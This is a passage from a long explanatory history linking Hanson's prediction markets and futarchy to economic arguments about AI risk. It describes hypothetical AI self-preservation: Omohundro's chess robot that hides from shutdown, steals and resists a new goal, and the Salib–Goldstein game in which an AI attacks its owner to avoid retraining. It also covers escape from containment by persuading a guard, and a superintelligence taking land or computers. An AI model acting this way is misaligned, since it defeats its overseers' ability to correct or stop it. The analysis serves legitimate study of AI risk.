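The rule also handles combinations well. Ten separate yes-or-no markets with *b* = 100 could lose up to 693 dollars in total. A single market covering all 1,024 combinations of answers has the same limit, since 100 ln 1,024 is also 693. In that market, a trader can bet that rain on Monday makes rain on Tuesday more likely. Hanson proved that with the logarithmic rule this bet leaves the estimated chance of rain on Monday unchanged. However, the computation needed to update all the prices can grow very quickly with the number of questions.

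The market scoring rule was the easiest of Hanson's proposals from this period to adopt, because it needed no constitutional change. *Hanson's Automated Market Maker* describes how to implement the rule and reports that many markets at Microsoft used it.

### The Policy Analysis Market

The United States government nearly ran a large public test of prediction markets. In *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, Hanson recalls that Michael Foster, a National Science Foundation official, persuaded DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, to fund work on these markets from 2001. One contract went to Net Exchange, a firm founded by a professor at the California Institute of Technology, with Hanson as a subcontractor. The firm's president, Charles Polk, named the project the Policy Analysis Market.

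The team wanted to forecast unrest around the world and how American policy would affect it. The Economist Intelligence Unit was to judge what had happened in each country, but it charged so much that the team cut the plan to eight nations in the Middle East. Traders would predict each nation's military activity, political stability and economic growth, along with American military and financial involvement there. Other contracts would cover worldwide measures such as global trade and deaths from terrorism.

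The most valuable prices would have been the conditional ones. A trader could have bet on what would happen to stability in Saudi Arabia if American troops left, and on how that would affect its neighbours and the price of oil. The design was not full futarchy, because no official had to act on the prices.

Polk, Hanson and colleagues explained in *The Policy Analysis Market* that the market would have been thin even with 10,000 traders. An expert on Jordan might have an opinion about one conditional question in thousands and find nobody to take the other side of the bet. Thin trading was already a serious problem in an early trial, where a dozen students with real money made only about a dozen trades in several days. The team then compared three systems in the laboratory. Six traders had five minutes to set 255 prices, which were enough to describe every combination of eight yes-or-no questions.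 A market maker built on Hanson's scoring rule was the most accurate, and the team adopted it. They had $50,000 to cover its losses, so they limited each bet to a few tens of dollars.

The team planned to open the market on September 1, 2003, to a hundred testers given 100 dollars each, and to admit the public in January. On July 28 two senators complained that the Pentagon was about to let people bet on terrorist attacks. The secretary of defense cancelled the programme the next morning. According to Hanson, nobody in Congress had asked the team whether the accusation was true or whether it could drop the offending parts.

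Hanson called the complaint false. He told Nextgov for *DOD's misguided bet on the future* (2003) that the project was meant to focus on "big, aggregate" conditions, such as a country's economy over a period of time. The design mostly supports his account, but the senators' complaint had some basis. A sample screen in the background of the project's website showed the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack as possible contracts. The design also allowed special contracts on single events if the operators approved them, and DARPA itself had told Congress in May about using markets to predict a biological attack on Israel.

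Belonging to an office run by John Poindexter also hurt the project. His Total Information Awareness programme had alarmed people worried about privacy, and the Senate had already voted to cut off the office's money for that reason.

DARPA's *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003) gave other grounds. It asked whether adversaries could manipulate the prices, and whether people would keep trading once the authorities used the market to prevent attacks. The second problem arises because traders who bet on an attack lose their money if the high price leads the police to stop it. A conditional contract avoids this because it applies only if the police take no action, and bets are refunded if they act. But DARPA had known about both problems when it funded the work, and manipulation was among the first things the team had studied. The cancellation shows that the public found the bets repellent, but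 it doesn't show whether the prices would have been accurate.

### What a flawed measure would do

Futarchy's other weak point is its formula for measuring welfare. Several of the thirty-three objections Hanson discusses in his paper describe ways measured welfare could rise while real welfare did not.

The crudest way is to falsify the figures. Hanson mentioned the proverbial Soviet factory that was rewarded for the weight of nails it produced and made a few enormous ones. He replied that rich countries already keep their GDP figures reasonably honest, even though much depends on them. Several agencies could also measure welfare independently, with the middle estimate becoming the official one. To steer a decision, a cheat would have to convince traders that the figures would be falsified only if the decision went one way, while hiding the plan from the police.

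This is a good answer to fraud, but a policy can exploit a measure without any fraud. If two parents stop minding their own children and pay each other to do it, GDP goes up and the children are no better looked after. A law that encouraged such swaps would raise measured welfare, and honest speculators would have to approve it. Hanson described this Goodhart effect in other terms, writing that speculators would raise the measure partly by raising its error, and that the easier it was for policies to push the error in one direction, the more harm a crude measure might do.

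He replied that businesses face the same problem when they set targets for a salesperson or a plant manager, and that it often seems manageable. He added that any government that pays attention to crude statistics also runs this risk. Both points are fair, but a minister can ignore a rise in GDP that has a silly cause, whereas under futarchy the policy would become law unless the veto market or a court stopped it.

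A related worry is that things that are easy to measure will crowd out things that are not. Teachers paid by test results may neglect everything the tests leave out, so economists have argued that a flat salary can be better. Hanson thought this comparison did not hold for speculators. Performance pay works badly for teachers because they dislike risk and nobody can see all their effort. Speculators are not much bothered by risk and make no hidden effort that matters here, so even a very noisy measure can go into the formula. He suggested, for example, paying independent commissions to rank the beauty and comfort of city centres.

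He was right about noise, because errors in a commission's ranking do not change what a trader expects if the ranking is as likely to be too high as too low. This reasoning does not apply to a ranking that developers can influence, or to a value that nobody has thought to include. The officials who carry out a policy also still make hidden efforts, even if the speculators who approved it do not.

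An exchange on the Extropians list in September 2000 shows how hard it is to write a safe formula. Hanson's first version averaged the logarithm of GDP. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, asked what would happen if the economy started doubling every few weeks, as some members expected it would one day. Hanson agreed that the formula would give "an immense weight" to policies that brought such growth sooner. He thought this was "as it should be", because becoming fabulously rich a year earlier is worth so much. He added that it would not be worth the sudden death of half the population, but he thought his measure got that right too.

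On a logarithmic scale, every doubling of the economy counts the same. If an economy that doubles every two weeks starts doing so a year sooner, it will be 26 doublings ahead at every later date. If half the population died and output halved as a result, the economy would lose one doubling. With later years discounted at 3 percent, the formula would therefore favour losing half the population to start this growth a year sooner, even if it were a century away. The square root that Hanson later preferred is worse still, because at the same discount rate any steady growth above about 6 percent gives an infinite score.

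Hanson was offering a first sketch of the formula, and voters could choose a better one. In *Reply to Moldbug*, on Overcoming Bias, he called GDP "only a first step". A veto market might well also have caught this mistake. Still, the formula was only one line long, and it failed in a case Hanson had considered. Other members of the list came to fear this kind of error in machines.

### Can voters separate values from beliefs?

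Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason who considered Hanson one of the most important thinkers of the day, doubted that futarchy could work on "anything but a very partial basis". In Marginal Revolution's *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* (2007), Cowen objected that democracy also lets people express themselves and maintains public morale and cohesion, and that computing the best policy is not its main function. He also argued that values and beliefs cannot "be so easily separated".

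Hanson had partly anticipated the point about expression in his paper. People would still vote on values, so they could express those as loudly as before. If they were fond of their illusions about policy, nobody would force them to study the prices. This does not fully answer Cowen's concern, because people who would accept a law they dislike after losing a vote might not accept one adopted because a price stayed high for two weeks.

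The objection about values and beliefs is more fundamental because it challenges the division of labour in Hanson's motto. Someone might support a minimum wage because it makes poor people better off, which is a belief that speculators can test. But the view that employers ought to pay a decent wage whatever the consequences is a value, and it belongs in the formula. Many supporters would give both reasons, and might not know which they would give up if the two conflicted.

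Under futarchy, representatives who wanted a particular road could write a large bonus for building it into the definition of welfare, and speculators would then have to approve the road. Hanson's remedy was to let courts strike down a definition that looked too much like a policy in disguise. But he also allowed the definition to count some actions as good or bad in themselves, so a judge would have to rule on whether voters valued a minimum wage in itself or only believed it would do good. Cowen thought nobody could draw that line cleanly. Hanson wrote that if the courts failed, the system would at worst turn back into something like ordinary democracy.

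The law professor Michael Abramowicz preferred to avoid a formula because he feared that legislators would define GDP+ poorly. In his "predictocracy", traders would predict how later evaluators would judge each policy. Hanson replied that judgments about single cases contain errors too. He compared them to points on a graph, where larger errors in the points call for a simpler curve through them. A simple formula might therefore reflect people's values better than their judgments of individual policies.

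This is sound statistics as long as the formula is used on cases like the ones people have already judged. The program that ruined the harvest had also fitted a simple line to its data, and the line was quite accurate for the doses that farmers had tried. Under futarchy, speculators would earn money by finding the policy that scored highest, even if it was unlike anything voters had in mind when they chose the formula.

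## 2001 to 2013: economic theory as a model of dangerous machines

Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast for superintelligence. In 1996, as a teenager, he published an essay online called *Staring into the Singularity*, which starts from the fact that computer speeds were doubling about every two years. If the researchers behind that progress were themselves programs, initially running at human speed, their speed would double after two years. The next two years' worth of research would then take one year, and the round after that six months. These times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + …), so in this idealised story speed grows without limit before the fourth year ends. The basic idea goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*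 traces the usual name for the process, "recursive self-improvement", to Yudkowsky's writing in 2001.

Yudkowsky wanted a machine much smarter than humans to be built as soon as possible. In a series of posts on Overcoming Bias in September 2008, he recalled assuming that if anything is truly right, such a machine would discover what it is and do it. If nothing is truly right, he had reasoned, nothing could go wrong. His institute, founded in 2000, set out to build the machine.

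He gave up this belief in stages. Around 2000 he began to work out what goals an AI should have if it found no moral truth, at first only as a fallback. The work made him think in technical terms about how a machine gets from knowing something to acting on it, and he could find no step at which intelligence determined the machine's goals. A machine could learn everything about human morality, use that knowledge to predict people, and still do whatever its design made it do.

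Microeconomics, the study of how individuals and firms make choices, already had this division. Economists take a person's preferences as given, whether good or bad, and work out how that person would best satisfy them.

### From consistent choices to self-protection

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro used this theory to argue that even a machine with a harmless goal could be dangerous. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he predicted that "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" would show certain tendencies unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

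His first step was to argue that such systems would come to resemble the rational agent of economics. In a talk whose transcript his company put online (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), he imagines a chess program that should also play checkers and has to choose between the two. It can do so with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. If a win at chess counts 3 and a win at checkers counts 1, a 40 percent chance of the first is worth 1.2 and a 90 percent chance of the second is worth 0.9, so the program plays chess. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that any agent whose choices meet a few conditions of consistency behaves as if it were maximizing a probability-weighted average of such numbers.

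An agent that breaks the conditions can lose money and get nothing in return. Imagine a program that has rented an evening slot on a computer. It prefers afternoon to evening, morning to afternoon, and evening to morning, and it will pay a dollar to swap its slot for one it prefers. A dealer offers it the afternoon slot, then the morning slot, then the evening slot. After three swaps the program is back where it started and 3 dollars poorer. If it began with 100 dollars, 33 rounds would leave it with one. Economists call this a money pump. No set of scores for the slots can describe the program's preferences, because morning would have to score above afternoon, afternoon above evening, and evening above morning.

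People have inconsistent preferences too, which is one reason the rational agent model describes them poorly. Omohundro thought the model would describe advanced machines better. A program able to rewrite its own code would have a reason to remove the loop in its preferences, because it cannot spend the dollars it loses to the loop on anything it values.

His standard example was a chess robot whose utility is the number of games it wins. Suppose it expects to play 2,000 more games and win half of them, and somebody walks over to switch it off. If the robot stands still, it wins no more games. If it hides, with a 10 percent chance of success, it can expect 100 more wins. A faster processor that raised its share of wins from 50 to 60 percent would add 200 wins. Money buys processors, so money is also useful to the robot, and so is theft if the robot can get away with it. A programmer who wanted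 to give it a new goal, such as winning at checkers, would be a threat, because the robot would then win fewer games of chess.

The robot protects itself because damage would make its goal harder to achieve, just as a haulage firm insures its lorries because losing them would hurt its business. This behaviour doesn't require anyone to build in greed or a fear of death.

The argument is less general than "any design" suggests. The theorem requires preferences to be consistent but puts almost no limit on what they are about. A utility function could give a high score to switching off when a person asks, although writing one that works in every situation is hard. A system may also have no preferences about the world's future. Today's best chess programs beat every human player but do nothing to stop anyone from closing them, because they score positions within a single game and their calculations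 do not include the computer they run on. Even the money pump depends on what the agent values, since a program that valued the swaps themselves would have got something it valued for its 3 dollars. Theorists later noticed that a market can be impossible to exploit and yet have no single utility function. Omohundro's reasoning applies to a system that plans far ahead, pursues some lasting state of the world and takes into account that its own survival affects the result. Companies have good commercial reasons to build such systems, because a machine that can run a long project is worth more than one that can only answer questions.

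Omohundro hoped to restrain machines the way societies restrain human sociopaths, who mostly obey social norms because other people watch for violations and punish them.

### A mind like a stock price

Punishment works only if people can catch the offender. Yudkowsky doubted that people could outwit a superintelligence, and he explained why with an idea from finance. His fullest explanation is in an article he wrote in the mid-2010s for Arbital, an explanatory website he helped start.

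Suppose a share trades at 50 dollars, and an ordinary investor thinks anyone who reads the news can tell it will be worth 55 next week. Professionals with far more money also read the news, and they would already have bought the share until its price was close to 55. The investor should therefore conclude that the reasoning has a flaw. The price may still be badly wrong, and next week the share may trade at 40 or at 60, but the investor can't know in advance which.

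Yudkowsky called a mind efficient relative to someone if it makes no errors that this person can predict and exploit. In one of his examples, a superintelligence estimates the number of hydrogen atoms in the sun. The estimate will not be exactly right, but a human should not expect it to be 10 percent too low, because the superintelligence would already have raised it if there were a good reason to think so. The same applies to actions. A beginner who thinks the best chess program has just missed a winning move is almost certainly mistaken. The beginner can predict that the program will win, but cannot predict any of its moves.

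This means a safety plan can't rely on the machine overlooking a strategy that its engineers have thought of. If they keep a dangerous machine off the internet, for example, they can't trust that it will never think of persuading a guard to connect it. A machine that is efficient relative to the engineers would have thought of that too, and would choose another strategy only if it worked better.

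Whether a price or a mind is efficient depends on who is trying to beat it. Kalshi's political prices, for example, were not efficient relative to a trader who knew Le's finding that they stay too close to 50 cents. Share prices are hard to beat because thousands of rivals make money by correcting one another's mistakes, whereas a single mind would have to find its own mistakes. The stock market shows what it is like to face something one cannot outguess, but it gives no reason to think anyone will build such a machine.

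The comparison explains how one person could admire markets and fear machines. An unbeatable price is useful because people can read it and act on it. But a planner that nobody can outwit is useful only if it has the right goal, since people couldn't stop it by being clever if the goal were wrong.

### One project against the world economy

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length on their shared blog about how an AI might get so far ahead. They debated whether to expect a local takeoff, a rapid rise in which one AI project outgrows the rest of the world economy. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collected the posts, and "foom" became the informal word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

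Hanson, though on the calmer side, thought growth might speed up sharply this century. He had estimated how fast humanity's numbers and output doubled in each era: roughly every 250,000 years among foragers, every 900 years among farmers, and every 15 years since the industrial revolution. Growth sped up by a factor of about 280 when farming began and about 60 when industry did. Another speedup on that scale would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Two changes of era are thin evidence for a third, and the oldest figures depend on guesses about prehistoric populations.

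Hanson's favourite candidate for the mechanism behind the next era was the "em", his term for an uploaded human brain. An economy can build factories much faster than it can raise and train workers, which holds growth back. If workers were software, firms could copy them as fast as they could buy computers. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) cites Hanson's prediction that the world economy would then take between a month and a year to double. If it doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

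Hanson was calmer because he expected many people to share in the growth. He opened the debate with UberTool, an imaginary company that sells tools for making better tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself and plans to go on improving until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

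The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart never claimed he would take over the world, but he had the right idea decades early and a skilled team. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are not enough, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

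Trade and imitation then spread the gains. A firm with a better process still buys inputs, so its suppliers benefit too. Rivals study its products and copy what they can. Suppose one project improves by 20 percent a year and everybody else copies it a year late. Its lead stays at 20 percent. If nobody can copy it and the others improve by only 10 percent a year, it is nearly six times as productive as they are after 20 years. Hanson thought that the first form of life wiped out all its rivals, while farming and industry produced much more even results, mainly because information had become harder to keep secret, and he found this encouraging.

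He listed over a dozen conditions that affect how far a winner pulls ahead. Yudkowsky accepted all of them and added another, which he called "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought this, together with the way early wins make later ones easier, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Engelbart's tools helped his programmers work but did not improve their brains, whereas an AI that improved its own design would bring a better mind to the next round of improvements. It also would not have to buy everything it needed, since it might take over poorly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against other AIs.

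Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs should have more of this cumulative advantage than teams of humans with tools. The dispute rested on a disagreement about method. Hanson thought new concepts were too easy to invent, and wanted to rely on ones that economists had tested on observable cases. Yudkowsky complained that the economic models treated AIs as cheap and numerous people, which ruled out by assumption the possibility that most concerned him.

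Hanson and Yudkowsky each had one good example. Hanson's example, Engelbart, is closer to the present, but Engelbart's group was small and short of money, and its tools could not do research. Yudkowsky's example, the human brain, led to a takeover that actually happened, but chimpanzees could not buy or copy what humans knew, whereas an AI company's rivals can buy or copy what it knows. Yudkowsky also pointed out that a runaway winner need not be a disaster, because the outcome would depend on its goals. Hanson cared less about a machine's values than about whether it would obey the law.

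The two debated again in person in 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm. In 2026 the firm announced a new panel on the same question, according to a sponsor's notice in Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026).

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky tried to turn the quarrel into a question that evidence could settle. An AI can use its thinking to find better algorithms or faster hardware, which then let it do more thinking. He called the gains from this process the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

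Small differences in such returns can have very large effects. Yudkowsky's example was the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones. The reaction doubled every two minutes and had grown about 16,000-fold when the team shut it down after 28 minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi had calculated this and pulled out the control rod a few inches at a time, but nobody has a comparable figure for machine intelligence.

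A rational agent would look for the most efficient way around an obstacle, and might steal computing power if that served its goals better than buying it. A uranium pile, by contrast, does not push its control rod back out. Yudkowsky therefore thought the problem belonged to microeconomics rather than physics.

A simple equation shows what needs measuring. Let *I* be a system's ability to do AI research, and suppose that it improves at the rate

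d*I*/d*t* = *cI*ᵏ,

where *c* sets the initial pace and *k* describes the returns. When *I* doubles, the rate of improvement rises by a factor of 2ᵏ. With *k* = 0.5 that is about 1.4, so the system improves faster in absolute terms but its percentage growth slows down. With *k* = 1 the rate exactly doubles, and growth continues at a constant percentage, like compound interest. With *k* = 2 the rate quadruples, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. That is the case in Yudkowsky's teenage essay.

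The table shows *I* when it starts at 1 and initially grows by 10 percent a year.

| Years | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |

In the last column, *I* becomes infinite after ten years. No real system can do that, so the equation must fail at some point, and *k* may well change along the way. The early rows are more useful. After five years the first two columns differ by about 6 percent, and nobody can measure research ability that precisely. By the time the last column is plainly different from the others, very little time is left.

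Yudkowsky described three futures that roughly match the columns. In the "intelligence fizzle", each gain takes far more thinking than the one before. For example, if improvement is the base-10 logarithm of the thought invested, 1,000 units of thought produce 3 units of improvement, and reinvesting those 3 units raises the improvement only to about 3.001. In that future, machines as able as von Neumann might be possible but not worth building.

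In "intelligence combustion", AI joins the world economy and gradually speeds it up. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. World growth has been roughly exponential for decades, even though people have been reinvesting their discoveries throughout. The economy is also so large that no single AI would contribute more than a small part of the progress in computer science.

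In the "intelligence explosion", one system improves itself faster than anyone can react. Yudkowsky argued that returns on better brains had not collapsed, since evolution did not seem to take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to get to *Homo erectus*. Humans went on to invent farming, science and computers, but they could never use these gains to make their own neurons faster. Here he borrowed from macroeconomics Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that a statistical pattern may vanish once a policy changes the conditions that produced it. Growth figures from a world in which brains stayed the same may likewise be a poor guide to one in which they improve.

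That is a good reason to distrust the old figures, but it does not provide new ones. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI solves protein structure prediction after its rapid rise. In 2020 AlphaFold, a specialised program from DeepMind, largely solved that problem without such a rise. The paper ended by posing the returns as an open problem.

### Measurements in 2026

Economists have since studied the exponent directly. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff, Halperin and colleagues (2026) call acceleration self-sustaining if technology grows faster the better it already is, with all outside inputs held fixed. In the equation above, this means that *k* is greater than 1. They report that better algorithms made AI about 700 times as efficient between 2019 and 2026, doubling its efficiency roughly every nine months. But the people and money behind that progress also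 grew. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort, and studies of past software and AI progress show the same pattern. The historical evidence therefore implies that *k* is below 1.

That record comes from research done by humans. If AI does the research, better AI also means better researchers, and this extra feedback could push *k* above 1. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one part of research ability, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. They set eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The AI under test proposed experiments, and a separate coding program, kept the same throughout, carried them out. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single high-end processor. They also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions,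 and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. A model that matches that attempt's score in half the processor time gets a 2.

The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, against $9,123 for a human expert, so the fizzle, in which thinking machines are not worth their cost, now looks very unlikely. The efficiency of leading models had doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and every three months since.

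However, the quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two findings are compatible because progress tends to flatten late in an attempt, so a model that is only slightly better than an expert may match the expert's final score in half the time. Someone who cares about how good AI can become, and not only how quickly it gets there, should be less impressed by the three-month figure.

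Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. None of the 540 solutions that the models submitted contained a component that was new to the literature, but the human experts produced none either. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI research mostly rewards persistence and the ability to combine known ideas, since companies care whether a method works and have little interest in theory for its own sake. If so, the lack of originality may not slow progress much.

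A bigger gap is that the test supplied the problems, so the models did not have to choose them. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models judged which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for the researchers' agreement with one another. The TasteVal problems also came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

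None of this measures *k* itself, but Jaffe and Sherburn used the model of Cunningham and colleagues to work out what their trend would imply if it held in the leading laboratories. The result depends on how much progress speeds up when researchers get better. In a fully automated laboratory, progress sustains itself if the number for this effect is above about 0.21, and the available estimates run from 0.15 to 0.3. If a third of the research budget still goes to humans, even estimates in the upper half of that range are enough only when experiments take up less than about 30 percent of spending.

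METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that it tentatively attributed some 80 percent of the speed-up to AI assistance. The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

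METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also bears on Hanson's point about leaks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Hanson's UberTool would do the same. The redaction also suggests that Anthropic thinks its rivals could make good use of what they learned, which is what Hanson would have expected. Researchers have studied whether AI as a whole will speed up much more than whether one project can pull away from all the others.

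Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed mainly about that second question in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They discussed a "software-only singularity", in which AIs with a fixed stock of computers keep finding ways to use it better, and this loop runs through many orders of magnitude before it dies down. Erdil gave the example of ten years of progress in six months, a 20-fold acceleration. The simulations in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* allow for roughly that acceleration. They suggest that progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than three times as fast and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a major new approach.

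Kokotajlo saw an over 50 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs better than any human expert before 2029. He thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, and expected this to quickly fix AIs' other weaknesses, such as needing huge amounts of data to learn. Erdil put the chance at around 20 percent because he thought the evidence for the feedback loop was too weak to justify more. His median date for full automation was 2040. In an earlier interview with Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu had expected human-level AI to take another three decades.

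## 2009 onwards: is it enough that machines obey the law and trade?

If no single project gets far ahead of the others, people will have to live among many capable machines. In a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson argued that people in that situation should worry much more about whether machines obey the law than about the machines' values.

Two conversations prompted it. Hanson had asked his law and economics students what kind of future robots they would like, and most wanted weak ones: short, stupid, easily killed and without values of their own. At a workshop after that year's Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, some two dozen experts were mostly willing to accept powerful robots but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson felt that both groups had missed the main point.

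### A country to live in, and one to retire to

Hanson starts with somebody who has to leave home and choose another country. People in that position would want a place where employers valued their skills, goods were cheap, and the law kept thieves and killers in check. Somebody choosing a place to retire would care less about the market for their skills, but just as much about prices and safety. Few people would look for a country whose inhabitants were sickly and stupid, or choose by comparing answers to a survey of values.

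He applied the same test to immigration. He argued that a country should want capable immigrants who obey the law, and that their other values have only weak effects. For example, immigrants who love hiking make the trails more crowded, and immigrants who share your taste in food make the food you like easier to find in shops. His exceptions were immigrants who might vote to overturn the law or be unhappy enough to revolt.

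At first robots would be like fellow workers, so people should want them to be as able as possible. Later, when robots could do everything far better, people would be like retirees. They would have no skills worth selling but would still own property, and in a vastly richer world the income from it should buy a comfortable life. As long as robots get what they want mainly by trading for it, Hanson wrote, "you shouldn't much care what exactly they want". A reader asked in the comments what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips.

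Hanson's best answer is a condition he mentioned only briefly, that robots use the same law among themselves as with people. A robot that robbed a human would then weaken the law that protects it from other robots. But a retiree moves to a country whose courts already protect foreigners, and Hanson did not explain why robots would keep one law for everybody if they could have a law for robots only.

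### Rules that outsiders can check

Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Everyone else prefers laws to values*. She granted that shared values would be far better in principle, just as trading with the world economy is good but it would be much better if that economy wanted above all to please you.

Her objection was that outsiders cannot tell whether a machine has the right values. A smarter agent may have a known goal and still make moves that nobody can predict, like the chess program that beats a beginner. That is one reason to fear it, since an AI asked only to settle a famous problem in computer science might seize more computers by force. The same unpredictability makes its values hard to check, because you would have to redo all its calculations to know whether a surprising action served its stated goal. It is easier to see whether it has broken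 a simple rule.

Grace also thought it was misleading to ask what values "we" should give an AI, because nearly everyone would have to trust whoever built it, much as citizens have to trust a government they barely know.

Her main evidence was organizations, which she called greater-than-human intelligences that already exist. People ask a company for cheap red paint and later find that its clever production method has polluted their water. They respond with laws, because they can't inspect a company's values. It is hard to establish whether a firm gave its staff proper toilet breaks, and virtually impossible to work out whether its break policy was the best one by some agreed set of values.

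This is a good argument for preferring rules wherever someone can enforce them. Hanson's and Grace's cases therefore both depend on no single agent becoming stronger than everyone else combined. Grace acknowledged that if the first AI is so powerful that nobody but its programmer has any influence, its values may matter most. After a local takeoff, nobody could punish the winner, and it would have no rivals for the law to protect it from. Grace thought such a sudden jump unlikely.

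### What trade pays the weaker party

Even without a sudden jump, machines may come to do every job better than people. They could still have reason to trade with people, because economists have known since David Ricardo, two centuries ago, that being better at everything does not rule out gaining from trade.

Suppose an AI can use an hour on one computer chip either to earn 100 dollars from research or to steer robots that service ten racks of computers. A person can service one rack in an hour, or earn 1 dollar from research. The AI is better at both jobs. But servicing a rack costs the AI 10 dollars in lost research income and costs the person only 1 dollar, so economists say the person has a comparative advantage in servicing racks. At any price between 1 and 10 dollars a rack, both gain if the AI pays the person to do that job. At 5 dollars a rack, the AI saves 5 dollars and the person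 earns 5 instead of 1.

The 10-dollar ceiling can rise or fall as the AI improves. If it becomes ten times better at research and no better with racks, it will pay up to 100 dollars a rack. If it becomes ten times better with racks instead, it will pay at most 1 dollar, and the person gains nothing by taking the job. The ceiling also depends on chips being scarce. If the AI adds chips until an extra chip-hour earns only 20 dollars, it will pay no more than 2 dollars.

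This arithmetic doesn't tie the wage to the cost of living. If food and shelter cost the person 12 dollars for every hour worked, no wage in the original range will keep them alive, even though each deal leaves both sides better off than no deal.

Yudkowsky made this objection in 2024, when some people were arguing that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* works through an example in which two countries trade hot dogs and buns. Trade saves the more productive country one hour of work in 26, and the less productive one five hours in 50. But the calculation assumes that the workers in both countries survive. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, yet many were sent to the glue factory because their work did not always pay for their hay.

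Trade can also be worth less than theft. Yudkowsky points out that European settlers did not necessarily gain more from trading with Native Americans than from taking their land. In the example of the racks, suppose the land that feeds one person could instead hold solar panels to power one more chip. Trading with that person saves the AI 5 dollars an hour, but the extra chip would earn it 100. The AI does better to take the land unless a fight would cost more than the difference. It may not have to break the law, since it can outbid any tenant who wants to grow food there, which would make the landowner rich but leave the tenant with nowhere to live. Hanson's retirees are safe from being priced out in this way only if they own enough property.

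Yudkowsky argues that the size of the solar system does not help either. Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light. The same share of the roughly 170 billion dollars held by Bernard Arnault, the luxury goods magnate, would be about 77 dollars. Arnault will not send a stranger 77 dollars just because he can afford to. The stranger also cannot get the money by selling him a cookie for 77 dollars if Arnault can buy cookies for less elsewhere.

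This shows that the small size of a sacrifice is not in itself a reason to make it. But it also means that a machine with even a slight concern for people might make a small sacrifice for them. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the essay's title on LessWrong, complained that Yudkowsky had not addressed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's argument that superintelligences might care about people a little.

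### Contracts with machines

The fullest modern case for relying on law comes from Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that advanced AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who wrongfully harms them. Companies, which they also describe as intelligent, misaligned and non-human, already have these rights.

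Salib and Goldstein begin with current law, under which an AI is its maker's property. A company will want to switch off or retrain an AI that pursues goals of its own, and the AI, if it can plan ahead, will want to prevent that. They illustrate the conflict with made-up payoffs. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000. Threatening the AI with punishment changes little, because it already expects its owner to turn it off.

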